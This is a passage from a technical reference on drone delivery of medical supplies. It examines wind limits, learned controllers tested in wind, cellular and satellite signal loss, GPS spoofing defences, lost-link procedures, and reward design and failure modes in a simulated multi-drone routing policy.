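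The manufacturers' limits are uncertain too. Gao and colleagues found no test protocols behind them and could not tell whether they referred to steady wind or gusts. If a limit of 10 metres per second refers to gusts, and the standard deviation of the wind speed is 10% of the average, the average has to stay below 7.4 metres per second. A figure's meaning can also change when researchers reuse it. After wind and drizzle forced down a drone in Manipur, Aggarwal and colleagues gave 10 to 15 metres per second as the wind limit for common drones. In the global study, the limit for common drones was 10, and 15 was a target for manufacturers.

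Oakey and colleagues compared 240 planned flights with weather records for March 2021 and found that 46 (19%) could not have flown, most of them on the three days from 10 to 12 March. The hospital could cover scattered cancellations with an occasional taxi, but a three-day storm requires enough vehicles to replace the whole drone service. Oakey and colleagues also report that Heathrow Airport has strong winds, with gusts averaging at least 14.4 metres per second, on 60 days in a typical year.

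*Comparative modelling of drone interventions with traditional logistics modes* estimates that samples in Southampton could arrive in as little as 33 minutes by drone, but that the time returns to 209 minutes when bad weather grounds the drones. Eight vans on shorter routes would cut the longest journey to 51 minutes, tolerate worse weather and cost slightly less than the drones, so they look like the better choice for routine samples.

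### Learned controllers in real wind

Most experiments with learned software in wind test the controller that keeps a drone on a given path, which is the layer below routing. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early test, which took place at the California Institute of Technology. The wind tunnel had 1,296 separately controlled fans and could produce winds of up to 12.1 metres per second.

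Neural-Fly learns from recorded flights rather than by trial and error. A 2.6-kilogram drone flew for two minutes in each of six steady winds, none above 6.1 metres per second. A neural network learned from those 12 minutes of data to represent patterns in the force of the air that were common to all the winds. In flight, the network stays fixed while the software adjusts a small set of numbers that combine the patterns to match the current wind. The controller then tilts the drone and adjusts its thrust to cancel the estimated force.

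In the test, the drone flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide, taking just over six seconds per lap. The table gives its average distance from the intended path in centimetres. The second controller, INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion), is an engineered method that measures the drone's acceleration and corrects any difference from the acceleration it commanded.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
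|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly stayed accurate in winds twice as strong as any in its training data, although its error tripled between still air and the strongest wind. At 12.1 metres per second, its error was only 1.4 centimetres smaller than that of INDI, a controller that does not use learning. The tests used one airframe on a short, fixed path, and twelve infrared cameras supplied its position. O'Connell and colleagues also flew the drone outdoors with GPS, where the average error was 7.5 centimetres, but the wind reached only about 17 kilometres per hour (4.7 metres per second). That flight shows that the method can work without the cameras, but not that it can do so in strong wind.

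Several later tests used much smaller drones. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports flying a 39-gram drone in gusts of up to 2.5 metres per second. The drone's average tracking error rose by 1.6 centimetres in the wind and by 1.1 centimetres with a 5-gram load swinging beneath it. In *Adaptive SINDy* (2026), a controller that estimates the wind's force from flight data completed all 15 runs in front of four fans, while a standard controller crashed every time. With only 15 runs, the first controller's true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

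Habel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *GustPilot*, came closer to testing a routing policy. Their reinforcement-learning policy chose the velocity of a 50-gram drone as it flew through a series of gates, and a conventional controller carried out the commands. They trained the policy in simulation with one gate and one fan, then tested it on real courses with up to six gates and four fans. The policy had no direct measurement of the wind, which peaked at 3.5 metres per second along the flight path.

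The researchers tested the same learned planner design with two low-level controllers. The drone completed 39 of 40 runs with INDI and 15 with a standard controller, so the large difference came from the engineered controller rather than the learned planner. With only one failure in 40 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 11%. Infrared cameras again supplied the position, and the policy ran on a computer off the drone. Habel and colleagues say that larger drones would need retuning and new tests.

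A baseline that crashes in every run can make a new controller look better than it is. In Huang's simulations, a standard controller crashed in every windy test, but its settings came from a drone about one-thirtieth the weight of the simulated one. A different conventional controller, tuned for the simulated drone, never crashed and stayed closer to its target than any of the learned controllers.

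Results from tiny drones are also hard to apply to delivery drones. Zango and Lan (2026), in *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, explain that air viscosity matters more for drones under 50 grams, and that gusts disturb them easily. Huang calculates that an 8-metre-per-second wind accelerates a 27-gram drone at about 8 metres per second squared, but a 0.83-kilogram drone at only 0.5. Flying a 50-gram drone through fan wind is therefore a demanding test of control, but it provides little evidence about how a 13-kilogram drone carrying blood would handle a 12-metre-per-second gust when its battery has to last another five kilometres.

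### How planners model wind

Some researchers who train routing policies simulate wind simply as a zone on the map where the battery drains faster. This can teach a policy to avoid the zone or save charge for crossing it, but the model leaves out wind direction. If the designer sets the extra drain at 33%, the correct average for a round trip in an 8-metre-per-second wind, the model predicts that a fully loaded M2 flying 7.5 kilometres will use 67% of its battery on each leg. The leg into the wind actually uses all of it, so the policy would send the drone out with no reserve when the model predicts a reserve of 33%.

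A constant wind vector, with one speed and direction everywhere, corrects this error but cannot represent a change in the weather. Suppose an M2 carries 2 kilograms both ways on a 5-kilometre route, flying out against a 4-metre-per-second headwind, and the flight is planned with the same wind behind it on the way back. If the wind reverses and doubles in speed, the battery runs out about 800 metres from home.

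Statistical turbulence models add random gusts whose strength and size follow standard formulas. Simulating these gusts tests whether the controller can hold the drone's path and whether the motors have power to spare. But in the usual version, gusts are equally likely everywhere at a given height, so a routing policy cannot learn that one side of a building is worse than the other. Real turbulence also differs from the formulas, and Huang cites airborne laser measurements and airliner flight data that show by how much.

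Computed airflow around buildings can show where wind is hazardous, but averaging the wind over time hides part of the danger. *GeoWind2Plan* (2026) describes an energy-saving planner that uses time-averaged wind around buildings. The planner does not account for the extra power needed in turbulence or the safety risk turbulence poses, and it assumes that the background wind stays constant throughout a flight. Cao and colleagues cite simulations of a winged aircraft in which using time-averaged wind underestimated how far the aircraft moved sideways and how much control effort it needed.

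Averaging over a year can hide even more. Cao and colleagues combine 16 wind directions into one annual average. If a street had an 8-metre-per-second west wind for half the year and an equally strong east wind for the other half, its average vector would be zero. They partly compensate by adding the gust allowance, and intend the map for early screening, not for deciding whether a particular flight is safe.

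| Wind model | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Zone with extra battery drain | Too little charge to cross a windy area | Headwind range loss, drift, motor saturation, missed landings |
| Constant vector | Early battery end on a long upwind leg | Gusts, wakes, wind that changes during the flight |
| Statistical turbulence | Drift, motor saturation, unsteady landings | Danger spots tied to particular buildings |
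| Time-averaged flow around buildings | Routes through strong local wind, high energy use | Sudden gusts and the motor saturation they cause |
| Time-varying flow around buildings | Drift and motor saturation in wakes, missed rooftop landings | Weather nobody simulated, buildings missing from the map |

Training a drone controller in more detailed simulated wind does not always help. Huang trained reinforcement-learning controllers in five kinds of simulated wind: none, single gusts, statistical turbulence, turbulence with added vortices, and a detailed airflow simulation. Each controller then flew in all five. The drone, a 0.83-kilogram racing model, had to hover one metre above the ground. Average errors stayed between 29 and 33 centimetres whatever the training wind, and crash rates ranged from 0% to 14%.

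Huang concludes that training with single gusts, the kind of wind that takes the least computation to simulate, performed best in every test. The results table does not fully support this. In the three most complex winds, the controllers trained on single gusts crashed in 2% of runs, while those trained with vortices never crashed. But each figure comes from 50 runs, so 2% is one crash. It is safer to conclude that the kind of training wind made little difference for this drone, which could produce thrust of more than four times its weight and whose motors never reached their limit. A 27-gram drone with less power to spare crashed in 36% to 58% of runs in turbulence at 8 metres per second.

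The finding applies to hovering and should not be extended to routing, because a hovering drone has no route to choose and no destination to reach before its battery runs out. Gusts that take little compute to simulate may be enough to train a controller, but a routing policy has to account for wind that differs between streets and changes during the flight, so the simulator used to train it has to include both kinds of variation.

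A drone can also estimate the wind as it flies. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) estimated the horizontal wind from the drone's own motion, with a typical error of 0.4 metres per second in simulated turbulence. For an M2 flying into an 8-metre-per-second headwind, that error would change the predicted ground speed by 5%, which a modest battery reserve could cover. But the estimate applies only to the air around the drone. To decide whether to turn at the next building, the routing policy would also need a forecast or a report from another drone that had just flown past that building.

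## Signal loss: radio measurements, navigation interference and lost-link procedures

"Low signal" can mean that the command link has failed, that the data a fleet shares are out of date, or that satellite navigation has stopped or is wrong. Any of these can happen without the others, and each calls for a different response. The last two can affect routing, because a wind report from another drone helps a routing policy only if it arrives in time and gives the right position.

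| Loss | Usual causes | Information still on board | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | Interference, a bad switch between masts, congestion, jamming | Position, route, battery charge | Nobody can stop or redirect the drone |
| Shared fleet data | A broken link to the server or to another drone, false positions from other drones | Own position, last report from each of the others | Decisions that rest on an old situation |
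| Satellite navigation | Blocked, jammed or false signals, a receiver fault | Orders and fleet data, motion from inertial sensors | The drone leaves its route and may report a false position |

### How far a drone moves in two seconds

The supervisor of a Matternet M2 follows each flight on position data that the drone streams over the mobile network. At its cruise speed of 16 metres per second, a two-second delay puts the drone 32 metres beyond the place shown on the screen. Melo, Kadota and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Cost of a Handover Interruption?*, turn this into a limit on how far a drone can be from its last report:

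r = r_min + v_max × Δ

Here r_min is the error in the reported position, v_max is the drone's top speed and Δ is the age of the report. The limit applies to the network's estimate of the drone's position, while the drone's own estimate may still be accurate to a few metres. If two drones fly towards each other and both reports are two seconds old, they could be 64 metres closer together than the screen shows.

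Late data can also cause routing errors in a drone fleet. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (Calyam, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned routing policy called CEDA, which needs a synchronised record of every drone and waiting patient. If a drone's report of a delivery arrives late, a second drone may set off for the same patient while another patient waits.

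A working link can still carry bad data. RNTF's *When GNSS degradation affects more than navigation* (2026), from a foundation that promotes backups to GPS, points out that poor satellite navigation also affects drone traffic management. A drone with a false position sends it to everyone else promptly and with no sign of a fault.

### Mobile coverage at flying height

Mobile operators tilt their antennas down towards people on the ground. A drone at rooftop height or above receives the weaker edges of many beams at once, with little to block them, so both its signal and the interference are often strong.

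For *Evaluating 5G Networks for U-Space Applications* (2024), Barrios-Muñoz, Bernabè and colleagues flew a drone with a radio scanner in Benidorm, a Spanish resort full of tower blocks, for 15 minutes at each of three heights. They counted a potential outage wherever interference and noise together were more than four times as strong as the wanted signal.

| Height | 4G potential outage | 5G potential outage |
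|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| 40 m | 22.9% | 8.4% |
| 60 m | 41.8% | 8.4% |

The average signal power was about a thousand times the usual minimum at all three heights, so a map of signal strength alone would have shown good coverage across the whole area. The scanner listened on many frequency bands without connecting. These percentages are for one band of each technology and show where a connection on that band would probably fail. Barrios-Muñoz and colleagues report similar results on the other bands, though a modem that can change bands might still do better where the outages do not coincide. The buildings average about 100 metres tall, so the drone was flying between them, and a route above the roofs could give different results.

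A moving drone also has to switch from one cell (the area one antenna serves) to the next, which engineers call a handover. Chintareddy, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild*, counted 217 handovers in an hour on a 4G network in a semi-rural part of the United States. The rate rose from 2.2 a minute near the ground to 7.1 at roughly 80 to 140 metres, although the signal was 30 to 100 times stronger there. The drone had a dozen cells in view, several of them almost equally strong, so small fluctuations kept making another one look better. UPS Flight Forward plans its M2 routes at a height within this 80 to 140 metre range.

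About half of these handovers shortened the round-trip delay, but the worst lengthened it by 275 milliseconds. Chintareddy and colleagues consider the high-altitude pattern unsuitable for command and control. That is true for someone steering by video, but the added delay matters little to a supervisor who can only tell a drone to hold or land, because an M2 flies 4.4 metres in 275 milliseconds.

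Longer gaps are more worrying. Melo and colleagues searched 547 recordings from commercial 5G networks for handovers that the network had logged as successful but that were followed by at least a second without data. A network operator's own handover statistics would not show these gaps. At 300 metres, a drone made 14.6 handovers per kilometre, and 16.9% of them were followed by such a gap, compared with 8.1% at 80 metres. The median gap lasted about two seconds at every height from 80 metres up.

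In the same researchers' simulation of a delivery corridor in São Paulo, drones at 60 metres made 9.7 handovers per kilometre under ordinary settings. If 8.1% of those handovers led to a gap, a drone flying 5.8 kilometres, the length of the Lake Zurich route, would lose contact four or five times per flight.

Keeping a drone connected to its current cell helps only up to a point. When a simulated network was set to switch cells less readily, handovers fell from 9.7 to 3.6 per kilometre and an operational risk score fell from 0.289 to 0.171. When switching was restricted further, handovers fell to 2.6 per kilometre, but the score rose to 0.221 because drones stayed on failing connections. The score is modelled and is not an accident rate, but the result suggests that a routing policy whose reward penalises every handover could learn to stay on a bad link.

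Satellite internet does not depend on mobile masts. Chintareddy and colleagues flew a Starlink terminal and a 4G modem together and found that 95% of Starlink's round trips took under 50 milliseconds, while only about 80% of 4G round trips took under 150. Both lost well under 1% of packets. On the ground, tilting the terminal 60 degrees to the south almost cut the connection, although normal banking in flight had no clear effect. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports similar delays, along with dropped packets and occasional link failures at high speed. The drone in that study relayed its connection to users over Wi-Fi, which also failed at a distance, so the satellite link may not have caused these problems.

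A drone's video can also crowd out its control messages. *AQUILA* (2025) describes how video keeps filling the connection after a handover or interference has reduced its capacity, until the control messages time out. Butler and colleagues expect drones in dense fleets to compete similarly for radio spectrum. Giving control messages priority over video deals with the video problem, and a second network helps with outage zones. *Drone delivery* (2021) found that combining several mobile operators' networks made these zones up to ten times smaller, particularly at height.

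### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) explains that satellite navigation is vulnerable to both because its signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, and because the civilian ones are public and unprotected. Cheap radio hardware and published code are enough to produce false signals.

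Interference can also come from the authorities. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports a "dramatic increase" in jamming by British military and police forces, largely to stop the misuse of drones. A jammer aimed at a hostile drone would affect a nearby drone carrying blood just as much. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical evacuation plane crashed in New Mexico in May 2026 while flying at night near the White Sands Missile Range, where a military exercise had knocked out its GPS. This does not prove that the jamming caused the crash.

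Jamming can also disrupt the command link. In *Mobility-Induced Sensitivity of UAV-based Nodes to Jamming*, Mykytyn, Yener and colleagues (2026) aimed a directional jammer at a 5G device carried by a drone over an airfield to measure how the signal and handovers deteriorated.

A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no fix, but a spoofed one reports a fix that looks normal, so the autopilot has to detect the error itself. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, compares each fix with its own prediction and rejects the fix if the difference is too large given the expected errors. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers fed false positions to PX4. The autopilot's position estimate followed them, and the check never reached its rejection limit.

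The Kalman filter example from the start of this reference shows why gradual spoofing is harder to detect than a sudden jump. In that example, K was 0.25, so the estimate moved a quarter of the way towards each new fix. Suppose the autopilot rejects any fix more than 20 metres from its prediction (an invented limit). It would reject a sudden jump of 100 metres. But if the attacker keeps each false fix 6 metres to the left of the latest prediction, the autopilot accepts every fix, and each one moves the estimate another 1.5 metres left. After 20 fixes, which take a few seconds, the drone is 30 metres off course and its software has raised no alarm.

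The PX4 test inserted the false values through software, so it shows a weakness in the check but not how easily somebody could capture a moving drone's receiver by radio, which also requires the right signal power and timing.

Comparing positions across a fleet may not reveal GNSS spoofing. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) describes an attack that shifts a whole formation together, so the distances between the drones still look correct. The proposed defence relies on the signal from one nearby transmitter reaching each drone from a different angle, unlike signals from satellites thousands of kilometres away. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) also lists encrypted authentication of the signals and cross-checks against cameras and inertial sensors as defences. Its assessment of machine-learning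 detectors is more cautious, because few realistic recordings of attacks exist to train them on and they are hard to validate in real flight.

### Flying without satellites

Inertial sensors can cover a short gap. If an accelerometer has a constant, undetected error b, the position error after t seconds is

½ × b × t²

If b is 0.05 metres per second squared (an invented figure), the error is 0.6 metres after five seconds, which is how long the M2 waited over Lake Zurich before it fired its parachute. After a minute, the error is 90 metres. On these figures, the drone has time to slow down and land, but not to finish a delivery.

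During longer gaps, the drone needs something outside itself to measure against. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes the winning system in a German competition. The system matches the shape of the terrain below with a stored height map. On one test flight, the team deliberately started it 32 metres from its true position, and it corrected itself to within about 4 metres once trees came into view. That would be accurate enough for the M2's flight corridor in Zurich, which extended 10 metres to either side, but it is the result of a single flight. The correction also depended on distinctive terrain, which the system would not have over a lake because the height map there is flat.

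In cities, a camera can do a similar job. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) presents a system that matches the buildings in view to a map of their outlines. An ordinary camera needs light and reasonably clear air, but the STSB lists the M2 for operation by day and night. An operator with a camera as the backup would therefore need either tighter operating limits or another backup after dark.

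### What the supervisor can no longer do

If the link breaks, the M2's supervisor can no longer command it to land, hold, resume or return, and loses the weather and air traffic information that might have prompted one of those commands. According to the STSB, the supervisor could never steer the drone manually beyond visual line of sight, even with a working link.

The lost-link procedure has to replace the supervisor's judgement. It starts when the onboard software has received no message for a set time, called the timeout. With a two-second timeout, the software would react to more than half of the gaps that Melo and colleagues found, or two or three times on a 5.8-kilometre flight by the estimate above. With a 30-second timeout, it would ignore nearly all brief gaps, but the drone would cover 480 metres before the software responded.

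After the timeout, the software has six main options:

| Option | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The gap is short | A building blocks the signal for as long as the drone stays there |
| Continue | The destination is close and clear | Something has changed at the destination |
| Return | The drone has only just left | The way back is long or upwind |
| Divert | A prepared landing place is near | People are using it |
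| Land on the spot | There is open ground below | There are roofs, traffic or water below |
| Terminate | The drone is out of control | The drone is flying normally |

*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) gives an example of the first failure, in which a drone loses its link behind a tall building, hovers until its battery is empty, and crashes. A better rule would be to return to the last point where the drone had a signal, which the software can easily record.

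### A return into the wind

Suppose an M2 drone is carrying 2 kilograms of emergency blood to a clinic 9 kilometres away, and the last 4 kilometres cross a town. A wind of 8 metres per second is blowing towards the clinic, so the drone's ground speed is 24 metres per second on the way out and 8 on the way back. The battery lasts 15.6 minutes. The link fails after 7.5 kilometres.

By then the drone has flown for 5.2 minutes and has 10.4 minutes of battery left. Continuing to the clinic takes one more minute. Returning to the depot, the supposedly cautious response to a lost link, takes 15.6 minutes, so the battery runs out 2.5 kilometres short even though it was healthy at the start of the flight.

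The furthest point from which the drone can get back is

(R/2) × (1 − (w/v)²)

where R is the range in still air, w the wind along the route and v the airspeed. For this flight that is 7.5 × 0.75, or 5.6 kilometres. If the drone first holds for two minutes, and hovering uses as much power as cruising, the point moves in to 4.9 kilometres.

Continuing therefore looks right at 7.5 kilometres, as the M2 was programmed to do in Switzerland, unless another aircraft is in the way. If an ambulance helicopter were coming in to land at the clinic, the supervisor could not send "hold" without a link, and the drone would fly into the helicopter's path. Landing on the spot would put the drone on a roof or a road, and firing the parachute would drop it into the town with no control over where. The best choice is probably to divert to a prepared landing place short of the clinic, if there is one, and have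 someone fetch the blood.

If a drone carrying blood lost its signal one kilometre from the depot, it could return in about two minutes, and the hospital could send the blood another way. If the cargo were routine samples, the delay would hardly matter. The right response depends on the drone's position, the wind, the cargo and what is below, so a single fixed response will sometimes be wrong.

Before take-off, a planner can list what the drone should do if it loses its link on each stretch of the route. The planner can calculate which options the battery allows in that day's wind and rank them by how well they suit the cargo. A learned policy could also weigh these factors, but a list is enough to take them into account. UPS Flight Forward's "safety zones" along the M2's route already provide part of such a list.

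Most of these options also require the drone to know its position. If a jammer blocks both satellite navigation and the command link, the drone cannot reliably return or divert without a backup like those described above. It can still slow down and land, or terminate the flight.

### Why a coin toss is a poor model of signal loss

Researchers who train routing policies usually simplify signal loss. In CEDA's simulator, each time a drone in a low-signal cell tries to move, it has a 0.5 probability of staying where it is, regardless of earlier attempts. The simulator places the low-signal zones along likely paths between patients and changes them every 500 steps.

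The model gives a policy an incentive to avoid poor coverage and takes almost no computing power, but it represents only lost orders. CEDA's shared record of drones and patients stays synchronised, and Calyam and colleagues acknowledge that they treat every position as accurate. The model also freezes a drone for one step when it misses an order, whereas a real drone would carry on to its last waypoint and start its lost-link procedure after the timeout. If the routing policy runs on board, its orders to the autopilot do not cross the mobile network.

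The timing of losses also makes a large difference. Suppose a drone needs ten commands to cross a low-signal zone, and half of all commands are lost. If each command is lost independently, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 1,024. If the link either works or fails for the whole crossing, the chance is 1 in 2. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a policy trained on independent losses will almost never have been exposed to the long outage that triggers a lost-link procedure.

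A two-state model comes closer to the measurements. The link is either up or down, and at each step it fails with probability a or recovers with probability b:

share of time down = a ÷ (a + b)

average length of a gap = 1/b steps

For a drone flying at 16 metres per second, the São Paulo figures imply roughly one gap in the link every 80 seconds, lasting 2.2 seconds on average. In steps of one second, the chance that a working link drops in the next step (a) is about 0.013, and the chance that a lost link returns (b) is 0.45. The link is therefore down 2.8% of the time. After one lost command, the chance of losing the next one a second later is 55%, compared with 2.8% if losses were independent.

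Packet-loss totals do not distinguish scattered losses from a continuous outage. Chintareddy and colleagues' 4G link lost 29 of 5,159 packets. If a drone flying at 16 metres a second sent one packet a second, 29 scattered losses would be harmless, but 29 in a row would leave it out of contact for 464 metres.

The share of potential 4G outages in Benidorm quadrupled as height increased from 20 to 60 metres, but CEDA's map is two-dimensional, so its policy cannot learn to descend for a better signal or to weigh that against the buildings lower down. Real dead zones also tend to stay in place, because masts and hills do not move. An operator can therefore survey a fixed route in advance, but a policy trained only on moving dead zones cannot learn to use such a survey.

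The largest omission may be signal losses that affect several drones at once. If each drone's reception is treated as an independent coin toss, the chance that five drones in low-signal cells all miss the same order is about 3%. But if one mast serves all five and fails, they all lose contact together. If each then follows the same procedure and returns to the depot, all five will converge on one landing area. Nobody will be able to separate them, and each drone will be relying on old positions for the other four.

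Recorded flights can improve the simulators. Melo and colleagues drew the length of each simulated signal gap from 133 real gaps measured at 80 metres. Handovers in their simulation still failed independently of one another, so a fleet test would still have to add a failed mast or a jammer to make several drones lose signal at once.

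## Simulation studies of learned routing policies

CEDA's coin-toss model of signal loss is one part of a large simulation, and its designers at the University of Missouri have published most of the rest. Their equations and test results are detailed enough to work out what a learned medical routing policy is rewarded for and how it fails. CEDA was published in May 2026 and revised that November. It sends five drones to as many as fifty patients after a disaster, while the same group's 2025 predecessor guided a single drone.

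Calyam and colleagues simulate a grid of 100 by 100 cells, 800 of which are obstacles. Each mission starts with 20 patients, and four to six more are added about every 60 steps until step 400. Each patient begins as stable, urgent or critical, with equal probability, and has a timer of 220 steps. A patient whose timer runs out before a drone arrives counts as dead. Wind zones drain the battery faster, and half of all attempted moves fail in low-signal zones.

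### What the policy receives and how it learns

At each step, the policy receives 22 numbers about every drone, including its position, its battery charge, the distance to its landing zone and its margin for a safe return. It also receives each patient's location, remaining time and triage weight (1 for stable, 2 for urgent, 3 for critical), a map of the hazards around the drone, and a summary of the mission. It then scores six actions: north, south, west, east, hover and land. The drone takes the action with the highest score.

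Researchers call these scores Q-values. Each one estimates the total future reward if the drone takes that action now and the best available action at every later step. In its simplest form, Q-learning corrects the estimate after each move by calculating

target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

and moving the old value part of the way towards the target. CEDA's discount factor γ is 0.995, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 61% as much as an immediate one.

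Suppose the network gives "east" a value of 10, and moving east takes the drone into a low-signal zone, which carries a 9-point penalty. If the best action from the new cell has a value of 24, the target is −9 + 0.995 × 24 = 14.9. Because the target is higher than 10, the algorithm raises the value of "east" despite the penalty.

In CEDA's training, the drones start by moving at random, and the share of random moves falls to a few per cent. The computer stores up to 500,000 past steps and learns from them in batches of 256, favouring those whose outcomes it predicted worst. It adds the actual rewards from five consecutive steps to an estimate of later rewards. One network picks the best next action and an older copy estimates that action's value, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Training ran for 12,000 missions and took 12.5 hours on one graphics processor.

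The five drones must also learn to work as a team. During training, a second network combines their Q-values into one team value, never giving a drone's value a negative weight. A drone that picks its own best action therefore never lowers the estimated team value, so each drone can choose its actions in flight without negotiating. The assumption that each drone's best action is also best for the team is weakest when one drone's best move depends on what another does at the same moment, such as when two approach the same cell. A penalty for coming within four cells of another drone makes this situation rarer.

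### The price of a low-signal zone

A drone pays 5 points to enter a low-signal zone and 4 points for every step inside it. Because half of its moves fail, it needs about two steps per cell, so crossing three cells takes about six steps and costs

5 + 6 × 4 = 29 points

The main reward for a delivery is

base reward × (steps left on the timer ÷ 300) × triage weight

With half of the 300-step scale left, reaching a critical patient earns about 33 points, so a drone that crosses a low-signal zone to get there comes out about 4 points ahead after the penalty. The designers intend the penalty to discourage such flights, but the policy may still send the drone through whenever the reward for reaching the patient is larger than the penalty.

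Going around a low-signal zone usually loses far fewer points than crossing it. The 33 points fall to zero over the remaining 150 steps, by at most 33/150, or 0.22 points, per step. A 20-step detour would lose about 4 points of delivery reward, plus small penalties for all the patients' waiting time. A well-trained policy should therefore cross a low-signal zone only if the detour is very long or the patient is inside the zone.

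Smaller terms in the reward can reverse the result. The policy loses 8 points for choosing a patient whose shortest route runs mostly through low signal, which would turn the gain of 4 into a loss of 4. The simulator also clips the total of the per-step rewards to a maximum size in each step, before it adds the reward for the delivery. Calyam and colleagues call this limit δ_max but do not give its value, which an assessor would need in order to know how strongly the policy was trained to avoid losing its signal. The policy would lose the full 29 points for the crossing if the limit were 10, but only 6 if it were 1, and crossing would then be worthwhile for almost any patient.

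A flat ban on entering low-signal zones would be easier to check, but patients inside those zones would never get a delivery. A penalty is therefore reasonable for some hazards. That reasoning doesn't apply to hitting a building, yet CEDA's reward also handles collisions by deducting points.

### When waiting pays

A patient's triage weight can change during the mission. The simulator gives each patient a probability of survival,

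S = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(a × t − b))

where t is the number of steps since the patient appeared, and a and b are random values from a range for each triage level. When S falls below one threshold, the weight becomes 2, and below a lower one it becomes 3.

This creates an incentive to deliver late. With values from the middle of the published ranges, a stable patient becomes urgent after about 110 steps. A delivery after 80 steps, with 140 left on the timer, earns 140/300 × 1 = 0.47 of the base reward. A delivery after 110 steps, with 110 left, earns 110/300 × 2 = 0.73 because the reward doubles once the patient is urgent. The later delivery earns 57% more, although the patient is sicker.

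The thresholds are not among the policy's inputs, and it loses points for every step that a patient waits, so it may never have learned to exploit this. Calyam and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may not fall steadily with delay, and they point out that average response times were shortest for patients who started out critical. Those averages are reassuring about critical patients, but they cannot show whether the drones put off some stable patients until they became urgent.

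The survival formula also raises a question about what a successful delivery means. In the 33-point example, the critical patient has 150 steps left and has already waited 70. Even with the most favourable values in the range for critical patients (a = 0.10, b = 2.5), the chance of survival by then is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.10 × 70 − 2.5)) = 1.1%

The drone earns its 33 points for reaching a patient who, according to the simulator's formula, is almost certainly dead. The simulator uses the formula only to set the triage weight, and it records a death only when the 220-step timer expires. CEDA's "mortality" is therefore the rate of missed deadlines. To estimate deaths, the simulator would need a much shorter timer for critical patients or a reward based on S itself.

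### Ten collisions in a successful mission

Calyam and colleagues compared CEDA with four other learning methods, all trained in the same simulator with the same reward. They then tested each method on 100 missions with patient locations and hazard layouts that were not used in training.

| Method | Patients reached | Drones landed (of 5) | Obstacle collisions per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 62% | 3.23 | 19.3 |
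| QMIX | 54% | 3.31 | 17.6 |
| VDN | 65% | 3.94 | 21.9 |
| MAPPO | 94% | 4.39 | 11.9 |
| CEDA | 96% | 4.75 | 9.9 |

CEDA had the best result in every column, but it still hit an obstacle about once for every five deliveries. Nearly all the simulated drones landed where they should, so they must have kept flying after most of these collisions, which Amazon's drones did not do after hitting the crane in Arizona. If every collision had destroyed a drone, CEDA would have lost its whole fleet of five about halfway through an average mission.

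CEDA's obstacles were on the map that the policy received, whereas the crane was missing from Amazon's map. Only a penalty discouraged CEDA's policy from colliding with obstacles, and it still collided ten times per mission after 12,000 training missions. The simulator already removes some actions from the policy's list, such as moves off the edge of the grid. Removing moves into occupied cells as well would probably have prevented nearly all of these collisions.

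### Which inputs the policy relies on

To find out which information mattered, the Missouri team removed one kind at a time without retraining the policy. They measured the landing rate, which is the share of drones that returned to their landing zones, and triage efficiency, which is the triage-weighted share of patients reached.

| Information removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Low-signal zones | Triage efficiency fell by about 14% |
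| Wind and other hazards | Landing rate fell from 0.91 to 0.22 |
| Triage weights | Patients reached fell from 48.1 to 32.2 |
| Battery charge | Landing rate fell to about 0.06 |
| Patients' timers | Triage efficiency fell to 0.19 |

The wind result is more worrying than the predictable trouble caused by a missing battery reading, because deliveries hardly suffered. Triage efficiency without wind data was still 0.93, so clinics would have seen normal service. Yet almost four of the five drones failed to return. An operator that tracked only deliveries might not discover the failed wind feed until drones started coming down.

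The reliance on wind data was also new. In tests, an earlier version of CEDA, which reached only 6.6 patients per mission on average, performed almost as well without the wind and hazard data. Calyam and colleagues described that robustness as valuable where hazard sensors might not be available. After they redesigned and retrained the system, the same data became essential. Reading the code of either version would not have revealed the change, so a team has to repeat this kind of test after every retraining.

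Leaving an input out of training is one way to avoid depending on it. Habel and colleagues did this with their 50-gram drone, varying the simulated wind between training runs without letting the policy observe it. Losing a wind feed therefore cannot affect that policy, but the policy also cannot plan a route around wind it has not reached. A delivery router needs forecasts to do that, so its designers must decide what it should do when the forecasts stop.

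### The same policy with real autopilot software

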